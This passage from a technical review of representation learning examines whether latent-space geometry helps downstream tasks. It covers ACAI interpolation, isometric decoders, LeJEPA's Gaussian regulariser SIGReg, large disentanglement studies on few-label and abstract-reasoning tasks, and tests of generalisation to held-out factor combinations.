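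ACAI came first in every column, and Berthelot and colleagues suggested a possible link between interpolation and useful representations. The other methods' results don't support a simple link. The adversarial autoencoder, which trains its latents to match a Gaussian, interpolated more smoothly than any other existing method, but on SVHN it did no better than the plain autoencoder or a classifier applied to the raw pixels (23.5%). The denoising autoencoder interpolated badly but still gained 55 points, compared with ACAI's 62.

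A smaller latent space was no substitute either. With 32 coordinates instead of 256, the plain autoencoder scored 26.2% on SVHN and ACAI only 34.5%. ACAI's seven-point lead over the denoising autoencoder in the larger space could be due to interpolation or to the critic, which trains the decoder to produce realistic images. A suitable control would keep the critic but train it on images decoded from randomly perturbed latents instead of mixed ones.

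Other methods still use ACAI as a component. *Rethinking Deep Clustering Paradigms* (2025) uses it to pretrain a clustering method, and reports that the decoded images are blurry and unrepresentative without it.

### Making the decoder preserve distances

Isometric and flat-manifold autoencoders act on the pull-back metric directly. A typical penalty is

E‖J(z)ᵀJ(z) − c²I‖²

where I is the identity matrix and c sets the overall scale. If the penalty is zero, every small latent step of a given length changes the output by the same amount, whatever its position and direction. For the ruler with c = 1, this rules out the cube decoder and leaves a decoder that copies z, possibly shifted or reversed.

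A decoder can't always be exactly isometric. If the data form a surface curved like a globe, a flat latent space must distort some distances, as a flat map does. Even an exact isometry doesn't guarantee good interpolation. If the latents of the line pictures form a circle, with one point for each angle, a straight path between two of them passes through the interior, which contains no latents.

Whether isometry helps also depends on which distances the penalty preserves. If the decoder outputs images, the penalty preserves distances between pixel values. Suppose moving an object across the picture changes the pixels ten times as much as turning it does. An isometric latent space then has a position axis ten times as long as its rotation axis, and a nearest-neighbour classifier will mostly group pictures by position. This helps with finding the object but makes it harder to tell which way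 the object faces.

The penalty also prevents the decoder from changing too steeply, which is an ordinary form of regularisation. Researchers could separate the two effects by penalising only the overall size of J and letting the decoder stretch some directions more than others. If classifiers do equally well on those latents, preserving distances was unnecessary.

### How to isolate the effect of geometry

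A general version of this test would compare autoencoders with the same architecture, number of latents and training data. One would have the geometric penalty and the others would have noise, dropout or weight decay, all tuned with equal care. Probes trained on a few labels would then show whether the geometric penalty gives any additional benefit.

A second step would keep the encoder trained with the geometric penalty but distort its latents with a known invertible function, such as the cube root in the ruler example. This destroys the geometry but keeps the information. If a probe needs more labels when trained on the distorted latents than on the original ones, the geometry was helping it. The result may depend on the probe, since a flexible one can learn to undo the distortion.

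Regular training data can also make a latent space more regular. In *Learning the Geometry of Admissible Hypotheses through Inductive Bias in Training Distributions*, Crowley, Ahmed and van Beek (2026) trained a VAE on differential equations they generated under increasingly strict scientific rules. Moving through its 11-dimensional latent space changed one type of equation smoothly into another, and the rules reduced reconstruction errors on a benchmark. But the benchmark equations obeyed the rules too, so stricter training data resembled the test data more closely.

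### The argument for a Gaussian latent space

Many current methods for learning from unlabelled images have no decoder. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, receives several views of an image, such as different crops, and learns to predict the latent of one view from that of another. An encoder that gave every image the same latent would make the prediction task trivial, so these methods need a way to prevent this failure, called collapse.

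Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue in *LeJEPA* that when nobody knows what tasks the latents will be used for, they should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction.

The argument begins with linear probes. If the total variance of the latent coordinates is fixed, the estimated weights of a least-squares probe vary least when that variance is the same in every direction. With two coordinates, the variance of the weights is proportional to 1/v₁ + 1/v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the coordinates. This sum is 2 for variances of 1 and 1, and 10.5 for variances of 1.9 and 0.1. But more variable weights need not make predictions worse, because an unpenalised probe can rescale its weights to compensate for the unequal variances and make identical predictions in both cases.

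The shape does matter if the probe has a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of 0.5 per example, the probe recovers on average 67% of a signal in either direction of the equal cloud. In the unequal cloud, it recovers 79% of a signal along the wide direction and 17% along the narrow one. Balestriero and LeCun prove that any unequal cloud does worse than an equal one on some task. An unequal cloud can also do better on other tasks, as it does here when the signal lies along the wide direction.

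Their main theorem concerns probes that average the labels of nearby examples. Where examples are denser on one side of a query, the average leans towards that side. For a small neighbourhood of radius r in K dimensions, the squared error from this effect, averaged over queries, is approximately

r⁴/(K + 2)² · τ² · J(p)

where τ² measures how steeply the correct answer varies and J(p) how steeply the density p does. Among distributions with the same total variance, the isotropic Gaussian has the smallest J(p). A similar bound holds for kernel probes, which give nearer examples more weight.

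The theorem assumes that the answer is equally likely to vary in any latent direction. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) shows that changing this assumption changes the best distribution, for instance when tasks link two types of input, such as images and text. The theorem also doesn't cover what information the latents contain, which depends on the prediction part of the training. It assumes a single distribution of latents, so it doesn't guarantee generalisation to unfamiliar combinations or new domains.

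### How SIGReg pushes latents towards a Gaussian

Comparing distributions directly is difficult in hundreds of dimensions. Balestriero and LeCun's regulariser, SIGReg, relies on the fact that a distribution is an isotropic Gaussian with unit variance exactly when its projection onto every line through the origin is a standard bell curve. At each training step, it works as follows:

1. Encode a batch of N images.
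2. Draw random directions in the latent space, typically 1,024, and project the latents onto each, which gives N numbers per direction.
3. For each direction, average e^{ith} over the projected numbers h, at 17 values of t between −5 and 5. This average is the empirical characteristic function, and it describes the shape of the distribution.
4. Compare it with e^{−t²/2}, the value for a standard bell curve, and add up the weighted squared differences.
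5. Average the result over all directions.

LeJEPA adds this penalty, weighted 0.05, to the prediction error, weighted 0.95. *LeWorldModel* (2026) applies the same penalty to a model that learns from video frames. An older method, VICReg, controls only the variances and correlations of the latents. Balestriero and LeCun argue that this is too weak, because very different distributions can have the same variances and correlations.

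A linear probe on LeJEPA's latents reached 79% on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Balestriero and LeCun also compared LeJEPA with I-JEPA, an earlier method, on eight other image collections. With all the labels, LeJEPA averaged 79.5% and I-JEPA 78.5%, although LeJEPA's network had half as many parameters and trained for a third as long. With one label per class, LeJEPA averaged 29.6% and I-JEPA 30.2%. An improved version of I-JEPA beat LeJEPA in both cases. These comparisons show that LeJEPA is a practical method, but the networks and training procedures differed in several ways, so they don't show whether the Gaussian shape explains its performance.

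### What 2026 tests found

Das and Chaudhari (2026) found in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that SIGReg can fail to detect partial collapse. They built batches of 256 latents that occupied only 48 of 64 dimensions and adjusted them to make SIGReg's penalty small. SIGReg's statistical test accepted every such batch as Gaussian. When the latents occupied only 32 dimensions, it still accepted 90% of batches.

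Testing more random directions does not solve the problem. If latents fill only r of d dimensions, their variance differs between random directions with a spread of 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)), or 0.010 for 48 of 64 dimensions. Chance variation in a batch of N images is about 2/N, which is almost as large (0.008) for 256 images. With 1,024 images it falls to 0.002, and the test detects the collapse. *VISReg* (2026) identifies a related weakness in SIGReg, which corrects the latents less strongly as they collapse.

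In practice, LeJEPA networks also fell well short of using all directions equally. Das and Chaudhari therefore built a stricter regulariser with a separate penalty for each of the three properties that define an isotropic Gaussian: the latents' lengths follow the right distribution, their directions are evenly spread, and length is independent of direction. They trained the same network on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the independence penalty.

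| Regulariser | Accuracy | Dependence between length and direction |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% | 86.8 |
| All three penalties | 79.98% | 18.7 |
| Lengths and directions only | 81.00% | 114.7 |

Enforcing the Gaussian more strictly helped, but dropping one of its defining properties helped more. Das and Chaudhari attribute this to the prediction objective. The views of an ambiguous image disagree more, and a shorter latent reduces the resulting loss. Length then becomes a useful measure of confidence, a relationship that a strict Gaussian would suppress. In a network trained with their final method, probe accuracy on ImageNet was 76.7% for all images and 91.8% for the tenth with the longest latents.

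SIGReg also regularises different latents from those used later. Like many such methods, LeJEPA applies its penalty to the output of a small extra network that users then discard. Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026) give an example in *λ-JEPA* where x is −1, 0 or 1 and the encoder outputs (x, 0), which uses only one dimension. The extra network can turn this into (x, |x|), whose coordinates are uncorrelated and both vary. They found the same problem in real networks. Their method also penalises small variances in the encoder's output, without requiring a Gaussian shape, and it outperformed LeJEPA on ImageNet and on average across eight other datasets.

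Giving every latent direction the same variance is not enough to make latents useful. Berthelot and colleagues rescaled every latent space this way before clustering. With 256 latent coordinates, the clusters matched the correct digit for 54% of MNIST images with the plain autoencoder and 96% with ACAI.

The best evidence for the full Gaussian comes from agents trained to play games. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) compares it with other regularisers. The Gaussian target improved results on 90% of the games, with an average gain of 305%. A penalty on the size of the latents improved results on 60%, with an average change of −1%. VICReg helped on about as many games as the Gaussian target but had a smaller average gain. The comparison distinguishes the effect of the Gaussian from that of several plainer regularisers, although a few games with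 very large gains can dominate such an average.

A Gaussian latent space can be hard to interpret. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) reports that SIGReg spreads information about the state of a simulated world over many latent directions. Probes can still recover the information, but plots of the main directions show less structure than those of a competing method.

### Recovering the variables behind the data

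Under stronger assumptions, LeJEPA's objective does more than spread out the latents. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, consider a world described by independent Gaussian variables, in which two views are related by

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · noise

The paper proves that the best possible encoder recovers these variables up to a rotation or reflection, whatever process generates images from them. Any latent coordinate is a sum of linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order functions of the variables. The linear part has a correlation of ρ between views, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ = 0.9, the quadratic and cubic correlations are only 0.81 and 0.73, so any nonlinear part makes the latents harder to predict. Rotations and reflections preserve distances, so the latent space is isometric, this time relative to the true variables and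 not to pixels.

In simulations with up to 2,048 variables, a linear readout of the latents recovered more than 99.9% of the variance. VICReg did just as well, which is consistent with the proof because the proof assumes only that the latents are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within a broad class of worlds, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian variables.

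They tested this on images of a simulated arm with two joints. The encoder recovered 95% of the variance when the joint angles were Gaussian, but never more than 50% when they came from the movements of a trained controller, though those movements broke several assumptions at once. The difference affected planning, since a straight line between the latents of a start and a goal gave a nearly straight movement of the joints with the first encoder but a longer, curved one with the second.

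Contrastive learning, another common method, trains the encoder to give two views of the same input similar latents and to keep different inputs apart. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can recover the geometry of the underlying variables only if the views are diverse enough. For any input, the second view must be able to reach every part of the space of variables that has non-zero probability. Ordinary image changes such as cropping and recolouring rarely meet this condition, because they can't, for example, turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat.

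If some variables stay fixed between views, an encoder can reduce the contrastive loss by shrinking the directions that vary, since this brings matching views closer together. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that such a distorted latent space can have a lower loss than any undistorted one. More data or a larger network would not remove this advantage.

They confirmed the effect with points on a sphere. In the simplest case, the inputs were the true coordinates, so an encoder that left them unchanged would have been perfect. With diverse views, a linear readout of the learned latents recovered all of the variance. When one coordinate stayed fixed between views, the readout recovered 6%. A corrected loss raised this to 63%. An encoder designed to invert the process that produced the inputs raised it to 99%, but much of the answer was built into its architecture.

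Zaliaduonis and colleagues compared three networks of about the same size on CIFAR-10: a convolutional network, a transformer and a network with no built-in knowledge of images. The convolutional network did best under every set of image changes, and its lead over the third network grew when they left out cropping. The true variables behind these photographs are unknown, so the experiment measured classification accuracy rather than how well the networks recovered the geometry.

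## Two large studies of disentanglement and learning from few examples

An encoder can keep every factor of variation and still mix them together, since rotating a latent space loses no information. Disentanglement methods try to give each factor its own coordinate. In 2019, two large studies tested whether disentangled latents let another model learn from fewer examples. More disentangled latents did not reliably make learning more efficient when the task was to read off one factor at a time, but they clearly helped early in training when the task was to solve visual puzzles. The more disentangled encoders also tended to keep more readable information about the factors, and later experiments suggest that much of the help came from this rather than from disentanglement itself.

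### The β-VAE and its relatives

In 2017, Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE, which is a VAE with the weight β on its KL term set above 1. Averaged over the dataset, the KL term is the sum of two quantities:

average KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z) is the distribution of latents over all pictures together. The first quantity, I(x; z), is the mutual information between picture and latent, which measures how much the latent reveals about the picture. The second is small when q(z) is close to p(z), whose coordinates are independent. A large β reduces both, so the encoder can fail to encode a whole factor, such as the cube's rotation in Dittadi's models.

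FactorVAE and β-TCVAE try to avoid this cost. They keep the KL term at its ordinary weight and subtract a separate penalty, the total correlation:

γ · KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(z_d))

The penalty is zero when the d coordinates are independent over the dataset, however much information they carry about each picture. FactorVAE estimates the penalty by training a second network to distinguish real latents from ones whose coordinates have been shuffled between pictures. β-TCVAE estimates it directly from each training batch.

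DIP-VAE instead penalises the squared covariance of every pair of latent coordinates and the squared difference between each coordinate's variance and 1. One version applies these penalties to the average latent that the encoder gives for each picture, and the other to the random samples passed to the decoder. AnnealedVAE lets the KL term grow towards a target that rises during training. This is meant to make the encoder learn one factor at a time, starting with the one that most improves reconstruction.

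### Why independence does not fix the axes

All these methods favour independent coordinates, but many different sets of coordinates are independent. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves an impossibility theorem based on this fact. For any two or more independent factors z with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, even though every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor.

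Suppose the factors are colour, z₁, and size, z₂, and both are independent standard Gaussians. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The new coordinates each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Uncorrelated coordinates of a joint Gaussian are independent, so u has the same distribution as z. A second world could have u₁ and u₂ as its basic factors, with each picture made by rotating u back to z and drawing the object as before. It would contain the same pictures as the first world, in the same proportions.

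A picture with z = (1, 1) has u = (1.41, 0). If its colour value rises by 1 while its size stays the same, u becomes (2.12, −0.71), so both coordinates change by 0.71. An encoder that outputs z is perfectly disentangled for the first world and completely entangled for the second. Someone who has only the pictures cannot tell which world they came from, however many they have. The FactorVAE penalty does not help either, because the total correlation is zero in both cases.

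The Gaussian is a convenient case because its cloud of points is round. For other distributions, the proof stretches each coordinate into a Gaussian, rotates the result, then undoes the stretching. This works even for points distributed uniformly in a square, which a rotation alone would tilt.

The theorem covers every possible way of producing pictures from factors, including very strange ones, so an architecture might still favour the right axes for the pictures people care about. Testing whether it does requires experiments and a way to score the result.

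### How to score disentanglement

The usual scores require the true value of every factor, which is one reason this research relies on artificial datasets such as dSprites and 3D Shapes.

The FactorVAE score measures how reliably a factor can be identified from the coordinate that varies least when that factor is fixed. The procedure draws a batch of 64 pictures that share one factor value, such as the same colour, and vary in everything else. It divides each coordinate's variance within the batch by its variance over the whole dataset and records the coordinate with the smallest ratio. After 10,000 batches, it assigns each coordinate to the factor that was most often fixed when that coordinate had the smallest ratio. The score is the share of 5,000 new batches in which this assignment gives the correct factor.

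The mutual information gap, or MIG, asks whether one coordinate holds much more information about a factor than any other. For each factor it is

(information in the best coordinate − information in the second best) / (entropy of the factor)

and the final score is the average over factors. If colour has eight equally common values, its entropy is 3 bits. A best coordinate with 2.7 bits and a runner-up with 0.3 give a gap of 2.4/3 = 0.8. Two coordinates with 1.5 bits each give a gap of 0.

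Both scores depend on more than how informative the latents are. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) follows a widely used scheme that separates three properties: how many factors each coordinate captures, how many coordinates each factor needs, and how much information the coordinates contain about the factors, called informativeness. In an example from *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023), a rotated artificial code kept a perfect informativeness of 1.00, but its FactorVAE score was 0.34 and its MIG was 0.17.

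Different scores can also rank two models in opposite orders. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the 2019 study, compares two models of 3D Shapes that look about equally disentangled to the eye. The first has a MIG of 0.66 and the second 0.33. On DCI disentanglement, which is high when each coordinate helps to predict only one factor, the first scores 0.77 and the second 0.94. The MIG falls when a factor is spread over several coordinates, but it does not directly penalise a coordinate for holding several factors.

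### Twelve thousand models

In the 2019 study, Locatello and colleagues trained six methods: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE. They trained each method at six regularisation strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength, on each of seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. All had the same convolutional architecture and ten latent coordinates. The datasets included dSprites, 3D Shapes, pictures of cars and toys, and three harder versions of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*.

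Stronger regularisation made the random draws from the encoder less correlated, as intended, but it generally made the average latents, which researchers normally use as the representation, more correlated. Only the version of DIP-VAE that directly penalises correlation between the average latents kept it low.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A model trained with a poor setting could therefore score higher than one trained with a good setting if it had a luckier seed.

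This would matter less if one could identify the successful runs. Locatello and colleagues tried using quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, but found no dependable pattern. They also chose the best setting on one dataset and used it on another. Under the same metric, the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one 59.3% of the time, compared with 80.7% when the dataset also stayed the same. So the limitation described by the theorem also appeared in practice for these methods. Some models were well disentangled, but identifying them required labels, which unsupervised learning is meant to avoid.

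### Accuracy from 100 labels

Locatello and colleagues then froze the encoders and trained classifiers to predict each factor from the latents. They used logistic regression and gradient boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. To measure how well a latent space supports learning from few labels, they computed

efficiency = accuracy from 100 examples / accuracy from 10,000 examples

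Higher disentanglement did not reliably raise this ratio. It was often associated with higher accuracy on the versions of dSprites and, to some extent, on 3D Shapes, but there was little or no association on other datasets, such as the car pictures.

The ratio is an awkward measure of sample efficiency. Suppose one encoder gives 30% accuracy from 100 examples and 32% from 10,000, while another gives 60% and 90%. The first scores 0.94 and the second 0.67, although the second is far better at both sizes. In their extended study, Locatello and colleagues found that some AnnealedVAE models similarly had high efficiency on the *Scream* pictures because they were poor with any number of labels. The ratio also does not reflect a gain that is proportionally the same at both sizes. If an encoder raises accuracy from 50% to 60% with few labels and from 75% to 90% with many, the ratio stays at 0.67.

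A second reason not to expect much from this test is that logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights makes exactly the same predictions from rotated latents as from the original ones, because it can rotate its weights to match without changing the penalty. A decision tree, however, splits on one coordinate at a time. If colour is z₁, a single split at z₁ = 0 separates warm from cold colours. In the rotated code the same boundary is the diagonal u₁ = u₂, which the tree has to approximate with many small steps. Trees should therefore benefit more from aligned axes, and there is a hint of this in the extended study. On 3D Shapes, models with higher DCI disentanglement and MIG were more efficient with boosted trees, and also more accurate from 100 examples. The same pattern was weaker on the car pictures.

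Locatello and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from their negative result. Few of their models were well disentangled, so the study provides little evidence about what good disentanglement could do. Training and test pictures also came from the same distribution, so the study did not test combinations of factors absent from training.

### Puzzles with a missing panel

Results were more favourable on a harder task. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) used puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. The same one, two or three factors stay constant within every row. For example, the first row might contain only red objects and the second only blue ones, while size and position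 vary. The solver has to work out which factors these are and choose the missing picture from six candidates. The wrong candidates come from changing the right one until it breaks the pattern.

The study used 360 encoders, one for each combination of the same six methods, six strengths, five seeds and two datasets, dSprites (with added colours) and 3D Shapes. For each encoder, van Steenkiste and colleagues trained ten reasoning networks on the frozen latents, 3,600 in all. These networks compare the panels in pairs, then give each candidate a score. Each network trained for 100,000 steps with 32 new puzzles per step, so none could succeed by memorising puzzles.

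Up to about 20,000 steps, encoders with higher FactorVAE scores led to clearly better puzzle accuracy. DCI disentanglement was a slightly weaker predictor, the MIG was a fairly poor one, and reconstruction error was much weaker than the FactorVAE score. By 100,000 steps, the link with disentanglement had largely faded and reconstruction error had become the better predictor. One would expect this if aligned axes make a solution quicker to find, while the final accuracy depends on whether the latents contain the necessary information.

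"Few examples" has an unusual meaning here. Each training step uses 32 puzzles, so 20,000 steps use 640,000 puzzles and the full run uses 3.2 million.

### Why the two tests can disagree

The layout of the latent space matters more for the puzzles than for the classification task. Suppose colour stays constant along a row and size varies. With aligned latents, the colour coordinate is the same in all three panels, so a network can detect the pattern by subtracting one panel's colour coordinate from another's. With the rotated latents from the example above, u₁ and u₂ both vary along the row, and only their difference stays constant. The reasoning network has to learn that combination and a different one for every other factor. Its only feedback is which of six candidates was right, which is at most 2.6 bits per puzzle. It gets no colour labels, whereas a classifier in the other study gets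 the colour of every training picture.

The studies also used different measures. Van Steenkiste and colleagues compared accuracy at a given stage of training, whereas the 2019 classification study judged efficiency by a ratio. On plain accuracy the two studies are closer, since Locatello and colleagues also found that more disentangled latents often did better. But the difference in measures doesn't fully explain the difference in results. In the puzzles the less disentangled encoders gradually caught up, so a ratio of early to late accuracy would also have shown that the more disentangled ones learned more efficiently.

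### Pairs of images as weak supervision

Both studies used methods that find disentangled latents only by luck. Locatello, Poole and colleagues showed in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) that training on pairs of pictures can make finding them much more reliable. The two pictures in a pair share some factors and differ in others, as neighbouring frames of a video often do, and nobody has to label which factors changed.

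The rotation example shows why pairs help. If only the size changes, by 1, the true latents change by (0, 1), so the colour coordinate stays the same. The rotated latents change by (0.71, 0.71), so neither coordinate stays the same. The rule that unchanged factors must leave some coordinates unchanged therefore excludes the rotated code. Locatello and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a known number of changed factors, any model of the assumed kind that matches the distribution of pairs must give each factor its own coordinate, though the order and scale of the coordinates can vary. The proof also assumes that the factors are continuous and that the pairs vary enough in which factors they share.

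Their practical method, Ada-GVAE, does not need to know how many factors changed. For each pair, it works as follows:

1. Encode both pictures, which gives two probability distributions for each latent coordinate.
2. Measure how far apart the two distributions are, coordinate by coordinate.
3. Treat a coordinate as shared if its distance lies below the midpoint between the smallest and largest distances.
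4. Replace both distributions of each shared coordinate by their average, then decode the two pictures and train as in a VAE.

A shared coordinate can carry only one value for the pair, so the encoder has to store whatever changed in the remaining coordinates.

Across five datasets, this method produced more disentangled latents than 9,000 unsupervised models, and it did best when few factors changed within a pair. Models with a low reconstruction loss on the pairs also tended to be well disentangled, so a user could select a model by its loss, without labels. The same loss predicted how well classifiers performed when one factor had a single value in the training images and other values in the test images.

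Locatello and colleagues also repeated the puzzle experiment on 3D Shapes. Encoders with a low reconstruction loss led to better puzzle accuracy when the reasoning network had seen few puzzles, and the advantage disappeared with more training. The timing matches the earlier result. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because the predictor was this loss and not a disentanglement score. A low loss requires latents that separate what changed from what did not, but also that keep the details of the picture.

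Pairs or labels matter even more when factors are correlated. If most large objects in a dataset are red, size and colour are not independent, so a method that requires independent coordinates has to learn something other than these true factors. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports this failure in a study of 4,260 models. A few labels were enough to realign the latents with the true factors after training.

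### Separating disentanglement from information

Van Steenkiste and colleagues expected the early differences in puzzle accuracy to come mainly from how the latents stored information, rather than from what they stored, because most of their encoders allowed good reconstructions. But an encoder can omit a factor that affects few pixels without much harm to the reconstruction, and this omission lowers the FactorVAE score. If an encoder ignores size, for example, no coordinate stays constant when size is held fixed, so the score's rule can identify size only by chance. A high FactorVAE score may therefore indicate that the latents are complete as well as separated.

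In 2024, Nai, Wen and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*. They trained 360 disentangling VAEs and 360 encoders with BYOL, a method that teaches an encoder to give matching latents to two altered copies of the same picture. BYOL's training objective has no term that favours separate coordinates. On the latents from each encoder, they then trained five relation networks like those in the earlier study and five transformers, for a total of 7,200 reasoning networks. The table compares the best encoder of each kind. The disentanglement score is MED, which can be compared across latent spaces of different sizes.

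| Pictures | Reasoning network | Accuracy, VAE | Accuracy, BYOL | MED, VAE | MED, BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | Relation network | 84.8% | 87.1% | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 3D Shapes | Transformer | 87.0% | 88.0% | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| dSprites | Relation network | 68.7% | 72.2% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| dSprites | Transformer | 66.4% | 78.1% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

On 3D Shapes the differences in accuracy are small compared with the spread between individual reasoning networks. Still, BYOL, whose latents were far less disentangled, matched or beat the VAEs, and on 3D Shapes it learned about as quickly. So good performance on these puzzles doesn't require separate coordinates. The comparison doesn't show that they are useless, since BYOL differs from a VAE in many other ways.

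To answer that question, Nai and colleagues compared the VAEs with each other. They measured informativeness by the accuracy of a logistic regression that predicts the factors from the latents. For each encoder, they found the five others closest in informativeness and subtracted their average disentanglement score from its own. A positive adjusted score means that the encoder is more disentangled than the average of these similarly informative encoders. The next table gives rank correlations with the accuracy of the relation networks on 3D Shapes, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

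| Score of the encoder | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| FactorVAE score | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| FactorVAE score, adjusted | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MIG | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| MIG, adjusted | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.05 | −0.09 |

Most of the FactorVAE score's predictive power disappears after the adjustment. The scores that had looked most useful were also the most strongly correlated with informativeness, whose correlation was 0.65 with the FactorVAE score and only 0.06 with the MIG. Nai and colleagues add that the earlier puzzle study had underestimated how accurately a linear classifier could read the factors, which made informativeness look less important than it was.

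A modest effect remains very early in training. After 1,000 steps, or 32,000 puzzles, the adjusted correlations are 0.26 and 0.28. The MIG is only weakly related to informativeness, and the adjustment barely changes its early correlation. Aligned axes may well give the reasoning network a short head start.

The adjustment could also remove too much. Logistic regression measures how easily a linear rule can read a factor from the latents, not whether they contain it. An encoder might store size in full but in a nonlinear form that a linear classifier misses. If training for disentanglement also makes factors easier to read linearly, then comparing only encoders that are equally easy to read hides that part of the benefit. The results do show that readable factors matter a great deal for these puzzles, and that placing each factor on its own axis adds little once they are readable.

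A sharper test would be to take a well-disentangled encoder, rotate its latents at random, and train new reasoning networks on the original and rotated latents. The rotation doesn't change the information in the latents or the logistic regression's accuracy, so any slower learning would be due to the axes alone. Zhou and colleagues did something similar with a scene classifier and saw almost no change, but they retrained its upper layers on plenty of data, so any early advantage would no longer show.

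### Newer comparisons

Researchers still develop methods with better disentanglement scores. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes disentangled latents as a powerful inductive bias for later tasks. Its method learns a gradual path from random noise to the compressed form of an image and divides each step among the factors, with a penalty for overlap. It scores higher than representative earlier methods on several datasets. But it changes both the architecture and the training objective, so an advantage over an older VAE on a later task could come from better separated factors or from more complete ones.

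Uselis and colleagues cite earlier work on CLIP, a family of models trained on images and their captions, in which models with more disentangled latents were more accurate on new pairings of attributes and objects. The same doubt applies here, because the correlation doesn't establish whether disentanglement caused the higher accuracy.

*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures separately how well latents separate the factors and how informative they are. It studies agents that must recognise from recorded experience which variant of a task they face. Training the latents to be predictable over time separated the factors better. A contrastive objective, which pushes the latents of different tasks apart, made the latents more informative. Using both objectives gave the best latents overall.

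## Tests on combinations of features left out of training

Most of the studies in the previous section trained and tested on pictures from the same pool, so they didn't test whether separate coordinates help with combinations missing from training. Other researchers have removed particular combinations from the training data and tested on those. Disentangled VAEs did no better than entangled ones. Both could fill small gaps in the training data but not large ones. They failed partly because the encoder often misplaces unfamiliar combinations in the latent space, especially when two factors affect the same pixels. Networks with a separate part for each factor generalise better, but they need a label for every factor and still make many mistakes.

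### Small and large gaps in the training data

The pictures in dSprites differ in shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) divided each of these factors into three bins, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. They trained VAEs with either one combination or a much larger range of combinations left out, then tested whether the VAEs could reconstruct the missing pictures.

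| Test | Missing from training | Still in training |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cell | Small ellipses in the bottom-right corner, rotated by 120 to 240 degrees | The other 242 cells |
| Missing range | All squares in the right half | Squares on the left, other shapes on the right |
| Extrapolation | All shapes in the right half | All shapes in the left half |

Each cell has ten neighbours that differ from it in only one factor, and in the missing-cell test all ten were in the training data. A network could therefore pass by treating a new picture like the similar ones it was trained on, without combining factors.

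The missing squares make up about a sixth of the dataset. For a square near the right-hand edge, every training picture with an object in that position shows another shape, and the nearest training square is almost half a picture away. A network that represents shape and position separately should still handle these squares, since the training data contain plenty of squares and plenty of objects on the right. Extrapolation is different because the training data contain no objects on the right, so no combination of familiar values produces one, and even perfectly separated latents might not help.

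Montero and colleagues tested an ordinary VAE, β-VAEs with β = 8 and β = 12, and FactorVAEs with three penalty strengths. They trained each model three times and reported the most disentangled run, which gave them a good chance of detecting any effect of disentanglement. All the models reconstructed the single missing combination, but none could reconstruct squares on the right or extrapolate, however disentangled they were. On 3D Shapes, the models again reconstructed a single missing combination but failed with oblong objects in half of the hues and with unseen floor colours.

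The models did fail in different ways. For a missing square, the more entangled models tended to draw a vague blob in the right place. A blob partly overlaps with any shape, so the pixel error stays fairly low across many pictures. The more disentangled models drew a clear but wrong shape, usually the one with the most similar pixels that had appeared at that position in training. Tonnaer's symmetry-trained VAE made the same kind of mistake with squares.

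None of these VAEs was perfectly disentangled, so Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder without an encoder, giving it the true value of every factor. Its average error on the pictures left out of training was lower, but it still couldn't draw squares on the right. Giving a decoder separate factors doesn't ensure that it will generalise to new combinations, because it can mix the factors again in its own layers.

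Reconstruction might be too easy a task to teach a network to recombine factors. A further experiment gave the network two pictures and the name of a factor, and the network had to redraw the first picture with that factor copied from the second. For example, it might keep the first object's position and size but give it the second object's shape. Training on this task produced highly disentangled latents even with β = 1. The table gives the network's error as a negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

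| Test | Disentanglement (1 is perfect) | Error on training pictures | Error on missing combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing cell | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
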